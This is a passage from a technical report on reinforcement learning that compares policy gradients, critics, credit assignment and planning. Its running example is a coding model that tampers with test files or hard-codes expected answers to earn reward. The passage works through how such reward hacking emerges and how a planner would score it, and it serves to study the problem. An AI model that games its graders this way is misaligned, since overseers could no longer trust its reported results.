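Heckel and colleagues also tried learning from groups in which every answer failed, by giving each answer a negative weight. On an arithmetic puzzle task where the model began with about 2.5% of its answers correct, this helped training reach about 80%, against 74% for GRPO and RLOO. It made no noticeable difference for models that began at 30% or 40% on harder mathematics. A negative weight moves probability from a failed answer to all the others, but it gives no information about which of them are better.

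### An exploit with a probability of 0.0001

The simplest policy has one score θ_k for each action and uses the softmax function to turn scores into probabilities. Raising θ_k by a small amount raises the log probability of action k at a rate of 1 − π_k and lowers that of every other action at a rate of π_k. Putting this into the policy gradient gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_k} = \pi_k r_k - \pi_k\sum_a \pi_a r_a = \pi_k\,(r_k - J)$$

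where r_k is the average reward for action k. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) build on this formula in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*. The slope depends on how much better than average the action pays, as one would hope, but also on how often the policy already takes it.

Suppose the coding model has two options. Honest work earns 0.2 on average, because the model solves a fifth of its problems. Tampering with the tests always earns 1, and its propensity, the probability that the current policy produces it, is 0.0001. The average reward J is 0.20008, so the slope of J with respect to tampering's score is 0.0001 × (1 − 0.20008), or about 0.00008. If the propensity were 0.01, the slope would be about 0.0079, roughly 100 times larger.

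Training does not get even the small slope directly, because it has to estimate it from samples. With 256 samples per step, the figures are:

| Propensity of the exploit | True slope on its score | Steps in which it appears | Average appearances per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.0000008 | 0.03% | 0.0003 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00008 | 2.5% | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.0079 | 92% | 2.6 |

When the exploit's propensity is 0.0001, the estimated slope on its score is right on average but wrong at almost every step. The exploit takes about 39 steps on average to first appear. Until then the estimate is close to zero, and what little remains depends on how the honest programs did. When the exploit does appear, that one sample contributes about 0.8/256, or 0.003, which is about 39 times the true slope.

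If each program has a one-in-a-million chance of containing the exploit, a run may never produce it. At that rate, the run by Li and colleagues that produced about 786,000 programs would have had about a 46% chance of containing no example.

Even with exact slopes, most of the time the exploit takes to catch on passes while it is still rare. During that period, with a step size of 1, its score rises by 0.8π per step and the honest score falls by the same amount, so the gap between them widens by 1.6π. A rare action's probability grows by about its current value times the increase in that gap, so π grows by about 1.6π² per step. It takes about 6,200 steps to climb from 0.0001 to 0.01, and then only about 70 more to reach one half. The average reward would therefore barely change for thousands of steps and then jump suddenly.

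The reward gap matters much less than propensity here. At a propensity of 0.0001, the slope would rise only from 0.00008 to 0.0001 if honest work earned no reward. It would drop to 0.000005 if honest work earned a reward of 0.95, so a model that already does its job well has much less to gain from the exploit.

Instructive feedback would have a much larger effect on this rare action. A single supervised example that presented tampering as the right answer would give tampering's score a slope of 0.9999, about 12,500 times the slope from the reward. A few such examples in the data used before reinforcement learning could therefore make an exploit likely enough for sampling to find it.

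This policy is a table with a separate score for each action, whereas a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. Rewarding one kind of shortcut might therefore raise the probability of a related one that no batch has contained, through the side effects described in the last section. The formula gives the direct effect of training on a rare action, but in a neural network, training on other actions can also raise or lower that action's probability.

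### Good actions that get rarer first

Given enough time, the policy gradient finds the best action in problems like this one. Mei and colleagues proved that with exact gradients the shortfall in average reward shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by the number of steps. The constant grows like 1/c², where c is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point in training. For c = 0.0001, 1/c² is 100 million, which makes the guarantee too weak to be useful for any realistic run. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that training with sampled gradients also eventually settles on the best action for any constant step size, but this can take a very long time.

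A rare action can also become rarer before it becomes common. In one case that Mei and colleagues plot, three actions have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, training converges quickly on the best action. If the first two probabilities are swapped, the second-best action takes over first, because the formula gives it a slope of 0.038 and the best action a slope of only 0.0085. Once it has taken over, the average reward is close to 0.9, so the best action has only a small advantage and a small slope.

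*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) gives a more extreme case with two situations, i and j. The policy starts by spending 80% of its time in i and 20% in j. As it learns to collect reward by staying in i, it visits j less, which slows its learning about what to do in j. Its share of time in j falls to about one part in ten million, and the average reward stays flat for a very long time even though a better policy exists.

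### Long sequences of actions

So far, a single action has earned the reward. When success takes many correct actions in a row, its probability is the product of theirs, and the gradient can be exponentially small in the length of the sequence.

Kakade and Langford illustrate this with a row of n positions and a goal at the right-hand end. In each position, two actions move the agent left and one moves it right. An agent that chooses at random takes 3(2ⁿ − n − 1) steps on average to reach the goal, which for n = 50 is about 10¹⁵. Until it gets there, every reward is zero, so any sensible estimate of the gradient is zero. They note that zero is quite an accurate estimate of the gradient's size, since the true gradient is tiny. But it does not provide the gradient's direction, which training needs.

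Better estimates would not solve the problem. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, proved a result for exact gradients on a similar chain of H + 2 states with four actions in each. If the policy chooses the one helpful action less than a quarter of the time in every state, and H is large enough, the gradient is no longer than

$$\left(\tfrac13\right)^{H/4}$$

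For H = 600 this is less than 10⁻⁷¹, too small to be useful in practice, even though the policy's total reward is at least 75 below the best possible. For longer chains, the curvature and further derivatives are exponentially small too. Similarly, for the loss with two basins in the last section, derivatives at the starting point gave no useful guide to a distant improvement.

The theorem is about methods that look for a small gradient. Agarwal and colleagues stress that algorithms designed to explore, such as E³ and R-MAX, solve the same chain in a number of attempts that grows only polynomially with its length. These algorithms record what each action has done in each state and plan routes to rarely visited states. In *PC-PG*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues attribute the weakness of policy gradients to their "being local in nature".

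A designer who controls the environment can get around the problem more easily. Kakade and Langford propose starting some episodes from states spread along the whole chain, so that a few begin next to the goal. Learning from another policy's attempts helps less than one might expect. To keep the estimate unbiased, each attempt must be weighted by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the other one, and Kakade and Langford note that reaching the goal this way would require exponentially large weights.

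An exploit that requires several unusual steps, with no reward until the last, is a chain of this kind. The model could learn it in short pieces, one at a time, if partial progress were rewarded or if the model already tended to take some of the steps for ordinary reasons.

### The gradient gap

Demski's *The Credit Assignment Problem*, a companion essay to *Partial Agency*, argues that a gradient is harder to get when learning to act than when learning to predict. A predictor can get its gradient from whatever happens, because it should move its prediction towards that outcome. An agent that gets a reward may not know which of its actions the reward was for, and it does not know what reward it would have got by acting differently. For example, a company that earned $100,000 this quarter cannot tell from that figure alone whether to give its chief executive a bonus or fire them.

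Demski concluded that gradients for acting have to come from something that already has gradients, such as prediction. The system first learns to predict how much reward to expect, then uses the predictions to judge its actions. Demski called the missing information the gradient gap, and found it unsatisfying that learning to act needs a second learner.

The policy gradient seems to be a counterexample because it needs no predictions about untried actions, and Demski's essay largely concedes this. For example, a company could pay its chief executive a fixed share of its earnings. This would sometimes reward bad decisions, but over many quarters the errors would cancel out and leave the right incentive. Demski still objects that this approach makes the estimates much noisier and relies on the same situations recurring often, which real life does not guarantee.

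One commenter on the essay argued that REINFORCE already learns to act with a single learner, and that additions such as learned predictions only reduce the number of samples it needs. Demski first replied that REINFORCE relies on dividing experience into episodes and credits each reward to the actions in its episode. The commenter suggested dropping the episodes and letting each reward strengthen all earlier actions, with less weight on older ones. Demski came to accept this as a plausible counterexample, though perhaps one that still needed situations to recur.

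The commenter seems right that the gap is a matter of degree. The true policy gradient does contain the missing counterfactuals, because it includes a term for every action, tried or not. But an actual run estimates the gradient from the actions it sampled. The estimate is good for common actions, but for an action with a propensity of one in a million, it is usually the same as if the action did not exist. In practice, then, Demski's gap remains for rare actions and nearly disappears for common ones.

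Language model training narrows it further. In the same discussion, Demski said that an agent able to output several actions at each step, and get feedback on each, would basically have access to counterfactuals, and that this requires a model of the environment. Coding models get this kind of feedback during training, because the computer resets the folder so that it can test 16 programs on the same problem from the same starting point. The resettable folder serves as a perfect model of the environment, but it only provides feedback on programs that the policy writes.

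### Critics

The second learner that Demski described is a standard tool, and its name is a critic. A critic estimates Q(x, a), the average total reward that would follow from taking action a in situation x and then carrying on with the current policy. With a critic, the gradient no longer depends on which action the policy happened to sample:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_a \nabla\pi_\theta(a\mid x)\,Q(x,a)\Big]$$

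The inner sum covers every action, so each action gets a signal at every visit to x. Researchers usually call such methods model-free, since the critic does not predict what the world will look like. Demski still considers the critic a model that predicts a single number.

In the coding example, a perfect critic would estimate 1 for tampering and 0.2 for honest work, so training would not need to wait for the exploit to appear. But the slope on the exploit's score would still be 0.00008, because a softmax policy's gradient multiplies each action's advantage by its probability, however the advantage is estimated. The critic would remove the noise, but the exploit would grow just as slowly.

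A real critic learns from rewards for actions that somebody took, so it can only estimate the value of an untried action by generalising. If no attempt has changed the test file, the critic's estimate for doing so might be close to its estimate for an ordinary edit, and the gradient would then not push the policy towards the exploit. The critic might also overestimate a useless action, and training would push the policy towards that action until the policy tried it and the critic corrected its estimate.

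### Separating skill from luck

Mesnard and colleagues point to another limit. The Q-function estimates what would happen if the agent took an action, averaged over chance outcomes, rather than the counterfactual of what would have happened in a particular episode with the same luck.

In one example, a girl named Alice joins a football game in a new city and plays badly, but her team wins because her teammate Megan is very good. Because the team won, REINFORCE makes all of Alice's actions more likely. An ordinary baseline helps little, since nobody knew about Megan beforehand and the expected chance of winning was 50%. A baseline that took Megan's skill into account in hindsight would put the chance near 100%, so Alice's mistakes would get almost no credit.

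With a full causal model of the game, the calculation has three steps: inferring the hidden circumstances, including Megan's skill, from what happened; changing only Alice's action; and running the model forward again with the same circumstances. Most learning systems have no such model, so Mesnard and colleagues looked for a method that doesn't need one.

Their method trains a network to summarise what happened after an action, in a form that predicts the total reward but contains no information about which action the agent took. The baseline then uses this summary. They proved that if the summary is independent of the action, the gradient estimate stays unbiased and the reward minus the baseline varies no more than it would without the summary. If the summary revealed the action, the baseline could account for the action's own effect, so the agent would attribute every outcome to luck and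 learn nothing.

They tested this on a game in which the agent can pick up a key in the first room, which earns no reward, and then collects apples in a second room. In a third stage, it can open a door for a reward of 1 if it has the key. In the hard version, each apple is worth either 1 or 10, fixed at random for the episode, and this variation hides the effect of the key. A standard method with a critic needed around three billion steps to open the door 80% of the time, while theirs learned quickly and reliably. When every apple was worth 1, both solved the game. The gain therefore came from removing the effect of random variation in the apple rewards. With either method, the agent still had to pick up the key by chance before the method could credit that action for the reward.

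Meulemans and colleagues ask a related question, whether the agent would still have reached the reward if it had taken another action. They build on *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019), which reverses the usual question and estimates how relevant an action was, given the outcome. For an action a in situation s and an outcome u, their contribution coefficient is

$$w(s,a,u) = \frac{p(a\mid s,u)}{\pi(a\mid s)} - 1$$

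The numerator is the probability that the agent took action a, given that u happened later. In the coding example, tampering accounts for 0.0001 of every 0.20008 of reward, so its probability given a reward is about 0.0005. That is five times its propensity, and the coefficient is 4. With this coefficient, the update can raise the score of tampering by 0.0004 each time any program earns a reward, including an honest one. About a fifth of attempts earn a reward, so the average increase per attempt is 0.00008. This equals the true slope, but the updates are now spread over thousands of attempts.

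The quality of the estimate depends heavily on which outcome is chosen. The 2019 method measured contributions towards reaching a particular later state. If every sequence of actions leads to a different state, as with programs that leave different files behind, only the actions taken could have produced that state, and Meulemans and colleagues proved that the estimate is then no better than REINFORCE. Their method avoids this by measuring contributions towards the reward itself. On a version of the key-and-door game, it kept working as the gap between key and door grew, while the 2019 method and the standard baselines got worse. These tasks had few enough actions to sum over all of them, which nobody can do for programs, although they note that sampling some alternatives would also work.

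The coefficient of 4 assumes we know how often tampering leads to a reward. In practice, a second network estimates p(a | s, u) from past attempts. If none of them involved tampering, the network has no data linking tampering to reward, and its estimate for tampering may settle near zero. The coefficient would then be about −1, and each honest success would slightly lower the exploit's score.

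## How a planner evaluates actions it has not taken

A planner predicts what would happen if an action were taken, so it can give a high score to an action that no attempt has included. A critic predicts only a single number, which it learns from the rewards of earlier attempts. *Leveraging Generic Problem Structure for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Young, 2024) defines planning as processing a model of the world, learned or given, to produce or improve a policy. Background planning uses imagined experience to improve a stored policy. Decision-time planning chooses what to do in the current situation, and a system can do it while its parameters stay fixed. The system proposes some plans, predicts the consequences of each, scores the predictions, and acts on the best plan.

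### The coding model and the test file

Suppose the coding model cannot find the bug that makes its program fail several tests. It proposes three options: keep debugging, hard-code the expected answers, or change the test file to match the program's output.

Next, the model predicts what each option would lead to. It predicts that debugging has a 20% chance of producing a correct program, which would pass under any grader. Suppose it also estimates a 60% chance that the grader runs the script in the folder, a 30% chance that the grader runs a clean copy of the same tests, and a 10% chance that the grader runs tests the model never saw. Tampering earns the reward only in the first case, and hard-coding earns it in the first two. If the model scores options by their chance of earning the reward, debugging gets 0.2, tampering 0.6 and hard-coding 0.9, so it hard-codes.

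None of these scores depends on how often the model has cheated before. Tampering had a tiny slope in the policy gradient because the model was unlikely to try it, but a planner scores it at 0.6 as soon as it is one of the options. New information also changes the scores without any training. If the model reads in a note that the grader always restores the original tests, tampering drops to 0 and hard-coding to 0.75.

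With the same predictions, the model would instead keep debugging if it scored options by the chance that the user ends up with a working program.

### Trees, robots and written reasoning

In board games, the usual planner is Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaZero used to play Go. As Young describes it, the search repeatedly walks down a tree of moves it has already examined, adds one new move at the end, estimates how good the resulting position is, and passes that estimate back up to every move that led there. When time runs out, it plays the move with the best record. The search proposes actions by walking down the tree and adding a move, predicts their results using the rules of the game, and scores them with the estimates passed up the tree. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) notes that a later system, MuZero, runs the whole search inside a learned model.

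Robots often use model-predictive control. In the version that Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, describe, the planner samples many sequences of H actions, runs each through a learned world model, and scores it by

$$G = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h r_h + \gamma^H \hat V(z_H)$$

where r_h is the predicted reward at step h, γ is a number that is usually a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less, and V̂ is a learned estimate of all the reward that would follow the last imagined state z_H. The planner shifts its sampling towards the sequences that scored well, carries out only the first action, observes the result and plans again.

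The cross-entropy method is a common way to shift the sampling toward better sequences. *Search or Scoring* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a planner that uses this method. In each of 30 rounds, the planner draws 300 sequences, keeps the best 10, and fits the distribution for the next round to those 10. One plan therefore takes 9,000 evaluations.

A language model can go through the same steps in text before it acts. It writes down a possible action, predicts what the test script would then print, compares this with the alternatives, and issues a command. One network does all of this, using its general knowledge of files and scripts as the world model. It may skip steps, for example by stopping at the first option. It can also test an action instead of predicting its result, for example by copying the folder, editing the copy and running the script there. This would show how the script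 behaves, but not whether the final grader uses the same script.

### What a planner varies and what it holds fixed

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to the parameters, while a planner keeps the parameters fixed and can vary an action or a whole plan by any amount. If a program fails five tests, the planner can evaluate an edit to all five expected answers without first trying the smaller edits that get no reward.

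A planner holds fixed only what its world model leaves out, which can be very little. The model can include the world's reaction to an action, which an ordinary gradient omits. For example, the newspaper's AI from earlier could forecast a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run, and each forecast would be accurate once readers reacted to it. An accurate forecast of p has an average squared error of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at 10% and 90% but 0.24 at 60%. If a planner's world model included readers' reactions and it scored these forecasts by squared error, it would avoid 60%. It would rate 10% and 90% equally, even though the first would probably prevent a run and the second would probably cause one.

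A planner can also account for its own future behavior. The term V̂ in the robot's score depends on what the system will do after the plan ends. A coding model could plan to edit the tests, collect the reward and then restore the original file. Unlike the policy gradient, a planner needs no intermediate reward on a long chain of actions, provided that it proposes the whole chain and predicts each step correctly.

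### What-if questions about old data

The world model often learns to make its predictions from records of past behaviour. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy only on a fixed set of such records, so the agent cannot try anything new. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as being "about making and answering counterfactual queries", which are questions about what might happen if the agent acted differently from how it did in the data. Offline learning cannot avoid these questions, because a policy must differ from the recorded behaviour to beat it.

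Most machine-learning methods assume that new cases will resemble the training data. Levine and colleagues call a mismatch between the two distributional shift and give two causes. A new policy reaches different situations, and choosing actions for their high predicted reward adds to the shift.

Suppose a policy trained to copy the best action in each recorded situation makes mistakes at a rate of ε in situations like the recorded ones. Over H steps, the number of mistakes can grow like H²ε, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar situations in which the policy keeps making mistakes. If the learner can also get the best actions for the situations it reaches itself, the number grows only like Hε. With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, H²ε is 10 mistakes and Hε is 0.1.

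Records can also mislead when they omit a factor that influenced both what a player did and how well it turned out. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) discusses a case in which a player's health goes unrecorded. An action may then look harmful only because unhealthy players tended to take it.

If 786,000 recorded attempts include no edit to a test file, they contain no direct evidence of what such an edit would do. But they may include many examples of programs reading files, from which a world model could work out that the script compares the output with whatever the test file contains. Critics also generalise, but Young gives theoretical and experimental results suggesting that generalising through a world model is inherently more powerful.

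### Missing plans, wrong predictions and deep searches

A planner cannot evaluate a plan that it never proposes. Jia and colleagues measured how much this matters on PushT, a simulated task in which a pusher has to move a T-shaped block to a target position. They had a known solution for every task and scored it with the planner's own cost, the predicted distance from the goal. The planner failed 20 of 64 tasks. In 17 of these, the known solution had a lower cost than all 900 candidate plans they had recorded, so the planner would have preferred it if it had been proposed. They also ran all 900 candidates in the simulator, and even a perfect choice among them would have solved only three of the failed tasks. On 96 other tasks, adding action sequences from stored demonstrations to the final candidates raised the number of successes from 62 to 78, with the world model and the cost unchanged.

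When a language model plans in text, its policy generates the proposals, so propensity matters for planning too. But a model may be much more likely to mention editing the test file than to do it. It can score the edit after a single mention, whereas the policy gradient usually needs the exploit to appear, and earn reward, many times. A hint in a file could have the same effect as the demonstrations on PushT.

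Predictions can also be wrong, and average accuracy is a poor guide to which errors matter. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, built a small grid world in which an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, while irrelevant things such as a wandering object also change. They added noise to a perfect world model, either to the features that matter for the task or to the others. Two of the resulting models had total errors within 1% of each other, but an agent planning with one reached the goal 97% of the time, compared with 37% for the other. A coding model could likewise predict everything else about the folder correctly and still be wrong about which copy of the tests the grader runs, which determines whether tampering would succeed. Language models do make such mistakes. *HalluWorld* (2026), which checks models' statements against controlled worlds with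 known facts, found that frontier models still made many kinds of errors about causes and uncertainty.

The computation needed to look ahead grows quickly with depth. The grid world allows four moves at each step, so there are 4ᴰ sequences of D moves. That is 256 sequences at a depth of four and about 17 million at twelve, roughly the length of the best route. Wang and colleagues searched four moves deep and looked up the values of the positions they reached. Larger planners sample sequences instead of listing them all, and use learned estimates like V̂ to stop early. Randomness makes deep search harder still. Young imagines a model that also simulates the leaves moving on trees in the background. Almost every simulated step would then create a new position, and the search would never return to one often enough to explore beyond it.

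Replanning after each action corrects many errors, because the planner sees what really happened. But it can't undo a first action that deleted the only copy of a file or sent a message to a customer. In training, the computer resets the folder after each attempt, so a bad action wastes only one sample. Outside training there may be no reset, and some actions are too dangerous to try at all. Levine and colleagues give the example of medicine, where a partly trained policy can't be allowed to treat patients. In such settings the planner has to rely on prediction instead of trial and error, so prediction errors are especially harmful.

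### The optimizer's curse

Even if a planner's errors average out to zero for each plan, the plan it chooses will tend to turn out worse than estimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed this for decisions in general. If three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 1, the highest estimate will be 0.85 on average. A planner that picks the option with the highest estimate will therefore overestimate its value by 0.85 on average. This average overestimate rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

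For n worthless plans with independent, normally distributed errors, the average of the highest estimate is

$$n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

where φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the probability that one error is below x. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* gives 5.015 as the average gap between the highest and lowest of 100 such errors. By symmetry, the highest is half of that above zero, so the best of 100 worthless plans looks about 2.5 standard deviations better than it is.

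*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof of the general result. Let c be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. The disappointment is c's estimate minus c's true value. Since b's true value is at least as high as c's, the disappointment is at least c's estimate minus b's true value. Since c's estimate is at least as high as b's, the disappointment is also at least b's estimate minus b's true value. That last difference is zero on average because the estimates are unbiased, so the average disappointment cannot be negative.

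The optimizer's curse weakens when the options really differ, because the planner then chooses the best one more often. With true values of −1, 0 and 1, the average disappointment is 0.54. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) traces the original paper's figure of 0.22 to a mistake in the simulation. The curse also weakens when the errors are positively correlated, since an error that raises every estimate equally does not affect the choice.

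A planner's errors can lead it to choose a bad plan when they are larger for some plans than for others. Suppose a familiar plan is worth 1, with an error of about 0.1, and the planner also considers 100 unfamiliar plans that are worth nothing, with errors of about 1. The unfamiliar plan with the highest estimate will appear to be worth about 2.5, so the planner will almost always pick a worthless plan. Even with only ten unfamiliar plans, it would pick a worthless one about 80% of the time.

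### Learned world models

A learned world model usually predicts well near its training data and badly elsewhere, so a planner that uses one usually evaluates untried actions less reliably when they lead away from that data. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* calls the planner "an adversarial consumer of its own model" because it searches for plans with high predicted reward and so finds the places where the model overestimates reward.

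Jia and colleagues tested planners on Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a door. The planner's cost ranked a successful plan above a failed one 94% of the time when computed from what really happened, but only 54% of the time, barely better than chance, when computed from the world model's predictions, as the planner has to do. In one case the model predicted that the chosen plan would open the door, but the door stayed half open. On PushT, most failures happened because the search had not found a good plan. A search four times larger found plans with better real outcomes there, at least with one of the two world models tested, while on Metaworld it mostly improved predicted outcomes rather than real ones. Running the same world models at lower numerical precision could turn PushT's failures into scoring failures, so the kind of failure depends on the model as well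 as the task.

Chen (2026), in *When More Planning Hurts*, varied the number of rounds spent improving a single planning decision in PushT. The system succeeded in 9 of 16 cases with 4 rounds, 8 with 8 rounds, and 7 with 12 rounds. All the changes came from one scene, where extra rounds improved the plan's predicted score but the task then failed. The sample is very small, and Chen does not establish why the better-scored plans failed.

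A larger comparison, *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), found that every planner it tested overestimated its reward, by about 2 to 2.6. Some of this overestimation was to be expected, because the training method deliberately fitted the value estimate to the high end of the outcomes in the data. The comparison found no evidence that a hybrid planner using gradients exploited the model more than sampling did.

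Lin and colleagues found that the value estimate V̂ in TD-MPC2, a widely used planning system, was off by 15% on a simulated task with 4 action dimensions and by 2,159% on one with 61. They attribute the error to a mismatch between the planner and the stored policy that V̂ is meant to evaluate. The planner collects the data, so the system rarely tries the actions its stored policy would take, and overestimates of their value go uncorrected.

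There is also a theoretical reason to expect any imperfect model to rank some policies wrongly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adapts the definition of hackable rewards from Skalse and colleagues, calling two world models exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. It proves that two models that rank policies differently are always exploitable on any set of policies that includes all the small variations of some policy, unless one of the models ranks every policy equally.

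As with hackability, this shows only that a reversal exists somewhere, and it may be tiny. So the paper also asks when two models can never both be wrong about each other by more than some amount ε. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any outcome of a single action, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. Reversals larger than ε are impossible if the planner looks no further ahead than

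$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

steps. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, this is 11 steps. A model a hundred times more accurate allows only 101.

Plans of this kind are not exploits in the sense used so far, because they score well in the world model but earn little reward when carried out. A coding model whose world model wrongly predicted that the grader would use the folder would tamper with the tests and receive no reward. Errors in the world model therefore limit how well a planner can cheat, although a failed attempt can still damage a user's test file.

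### Remedies and what they cost

Smith and Winkler correct for this by combining each estimate with a prior expectation about what such options are worth. Suppose the planner with 100 unfamiliar plans expected their true values to be spread around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. It should then multiply each of their estimates by 0.5²/(0.5² + 1²), or 0.2, which cuts the apparent 2.5 to 0.5. The familiar plan's estimate barely changes because its error is small, so the planner chooses that plan. Ben-Haim points out that it is difficult to know where these probabilities should come from.

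An ensemble is a set of world models that the planner uses together. If their errors were independent, averaging four of them would halve the error, and the best of 100 worthless plans would look 1.25 standard deviations too good instead of 2.5. But models trained on the same data tend to share some mistakes, which averaging does not remove. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans* (2026) reports better decisions from combining several versions of a model. It also notes that using M versions takes M times as much computation and cannot repair a wrong objective, so an ensemble would not stop a planner from finding an exploit that really works.

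Penalties for unfamiliar actions address the problem more directly. MOReL, an offline method from 2020, treats any step about which its models are too uncertain as a dead end. Lin and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the stored policy close to the actions the planner has taken, which takes fewer than ten lines of code and no extra computation. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) uses a term of the same kind for robot control, which subtracts

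$$\beta\,\big(-\log \mu(a)\big)$$

from the score of action a. Here μ(a) is the probability of the action under the planner's recorded choices, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

In these systems the penalty shapes the stored policy, but the coding example shows what it would do inside a planner. Suppose μ is 0.0001 for tampering, 0.05 for hard-coding and 0.9 for debugging, and β is 0.05. The scores fall from 0.6 to 0.14 for tampering, from 0.9 to 0.75 for hard-coding, and from 0.2 to about 0.19 for debugging. Tampering now scores below honest work, but hard-coding still scores highest because it is more common in the records than tampering. The penalty would lower the score of an untried good solution just as much as it lowers the score of tampering. Lin and colleagues left their planner unconstrained for a similar reason, since they expected a constraint on its search to harm exploration.

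Other methods limit how much the planner relies on the world model. *Second Thoughts* (2026) lets a planned action replace the stored policy's choice only if its predicted advantage is larger than the variation between repeated predictions for the policy's own actions. *CriticJEPA* (2026) uses the world model mainly to judge plans that come from elsewhere, and makes only short corrections to them. On Metaworld, Jia and colleagues went further and ignored the model altogether, carrying out the average of the 30 most similar stretches of recorded demonstrations. This solved 127 of 168 new tasks, while letting the model choose among demonstrations solved at most 87. Averaging demonstrations works only if they already contain something close to a solution, so it gives up most of the planner's ability to evaluate actions that nobody has tried.

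## Selection, control, and methods that combine gradients with planning

The report so far has mostly covered gradients in training and planning in systems that act with fixed parameters, but many methods combine the two. A planner can use gradients to improve a plan, and a training run can learn from a planner's predictions. People sometimes treat the contrast between gradients and planning as the same as several better-known distinctions that sound similar.

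### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Demski divides optimisation into two kinds. A selection process can produce any option in its search space and get feedback on it, and only its final output matters. A control process takes a single path through the world, and each choice affects which choices come later. Demski's standard example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which cannot try several routes and keep the best one. Demski describes the two kinds as clusters of examples and does not formally define them.

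Demski counts both training by gradient descent and planning by game-tree search as selection, because both go through many options and output one. Playing a chess game is control, because the program cannot take a move back. A chess program that uses tree search is therefore a controller with a selection process inside it. Control doesn't require planning, though. Demski suggests that a guided missile may use a simple model to track its target and then set its course by formula, without comparing plans.

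Training the coding model is selection, because only the finished model matters. Its work in a user's folder is control, but if it copies the folder and tries several edits in the copy, it is selecting again. Gradient descent can also become control, as when a network is trained live on a website's users. Demski notes that people would hesitate to do this because the network's performance can fall for a while before it improves.

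### Searching the world and searching a model

*Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (Wentworth, 2021) distinguishes search that works on things in the world from search that works on things in a model. Suppose someone wants the heaviest rock in a pile that weighs no more than a reference weight. They can put the rocks on a balance one at a time, throw away any that are heavier than the reference, and keep the heaviest of the rest so far. Or they can weigh every rock first, type the weights into a spreadsheet, and run the same algorithm on the numbers.

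The spreadsheet takes effort to make but can serve many later tasks. One commenter on the essay pointed out that finding the right rock among a thousand takes only about ten comparisons with the reference weight if the list is sorted. The balance needs at least a thousand comparisons, but it relies on fewer assumptions, since nobody can mistype a weight or lose track of which rock is which. Another commenter added that the spreadsheet must contain the right facts, because a list of weights is useless if the task turns out to be finding the most beautiful rock.

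Planning searches a model of the environment, but gradient training can search either a model or the environment itself. The coding model's policy gradient uses scores from a script that actually runs, while a robot controller trained in a physics simulator learns from a model. Some commenters thought the distinction was a matter of degree. The copied folder supports their view, because it is both a real folder and a model of the original.

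Reinforcement learning researchers draw a similar distinction between model-based and model-free learning. *DreamerNav*, a paper on robot navigation, defines model-based learning as building an internal model of the environment to guide decisions or improve the policy, and model-free learning as learning purely from interaction. A model-based system need not plan when it acts. For example, *Uncovering Untapped Potential in Sample-Efficient World Model Agents* (2025) compares its agent with other "planning-free world models". A model-free system can also plan, since a language model trained only on rewards from real test runs can work out in text what an edit would do.

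The idea of testing actions in a model predates these systems. In 1960, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that all real gains in knowledge come from blind variation and selective retention, that is, producing variants without knowing which will work and keeping those that do. On this account, thinking is trial and error on mental substitutes for real things. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett classified creatures by how they test actions. Skinnerian creatures try actions in the world and repeat the ones that work, while Popperian creatures first test actions against an inner model of the world, so they can reject a bad action without being killed by it.

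Policy gradients are roughly Skinnerian, and planners are roughly Popperian. A language model learning to predict the next word also uses gradient descent, but it isn't Skinnerian, because each step raises the score of the right word even if the model never guessed it. Training and planning both count as variation and retention in Campbell's account, so it doesn't separate them.

### Whether gradient descent is selection

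*Optimisation* (Douglas, 2026) draws a distinction closer to the one between gradients and planning. When something is very good at achieving an outcome, predictions about how to achieve that outcome may guide its behaviour, or some process may have selected the behaviour because it worked. Douglas lists gradient descent on Atari games as selective, tree search in Connect Four as predictive, and AlphaZero as a "weird mix". Selection does not require a gradient, since bacteria evolve antibiotic resistance without anything computing one.

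Douglas warns against mistaking selected behaviour for planned behaviour, because selected behaviour usually generalises worse. Suppose training gave the coding model a habit of editing test files. It might keep editing them even where the grader restores the original tests, while a planner that knew this would stop.

A commenter objected that gradient descent is not selection, because selection removes some members of a varied population, whereas gradient descent has one set of parameters and rejects nothing. Another commenter replied that gradient descent can be seen as using the local slope to select among all the possible small steps, and that natural selection also works locally and with little or no foresight.

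A short calculation supports the reply. Make many copies of a model with parameters θ, and give each copy a random change δ. Each parameter's change is independent, with mean zero and a small variance σ². If F is the score, where higher is better, the average change weighted by score is

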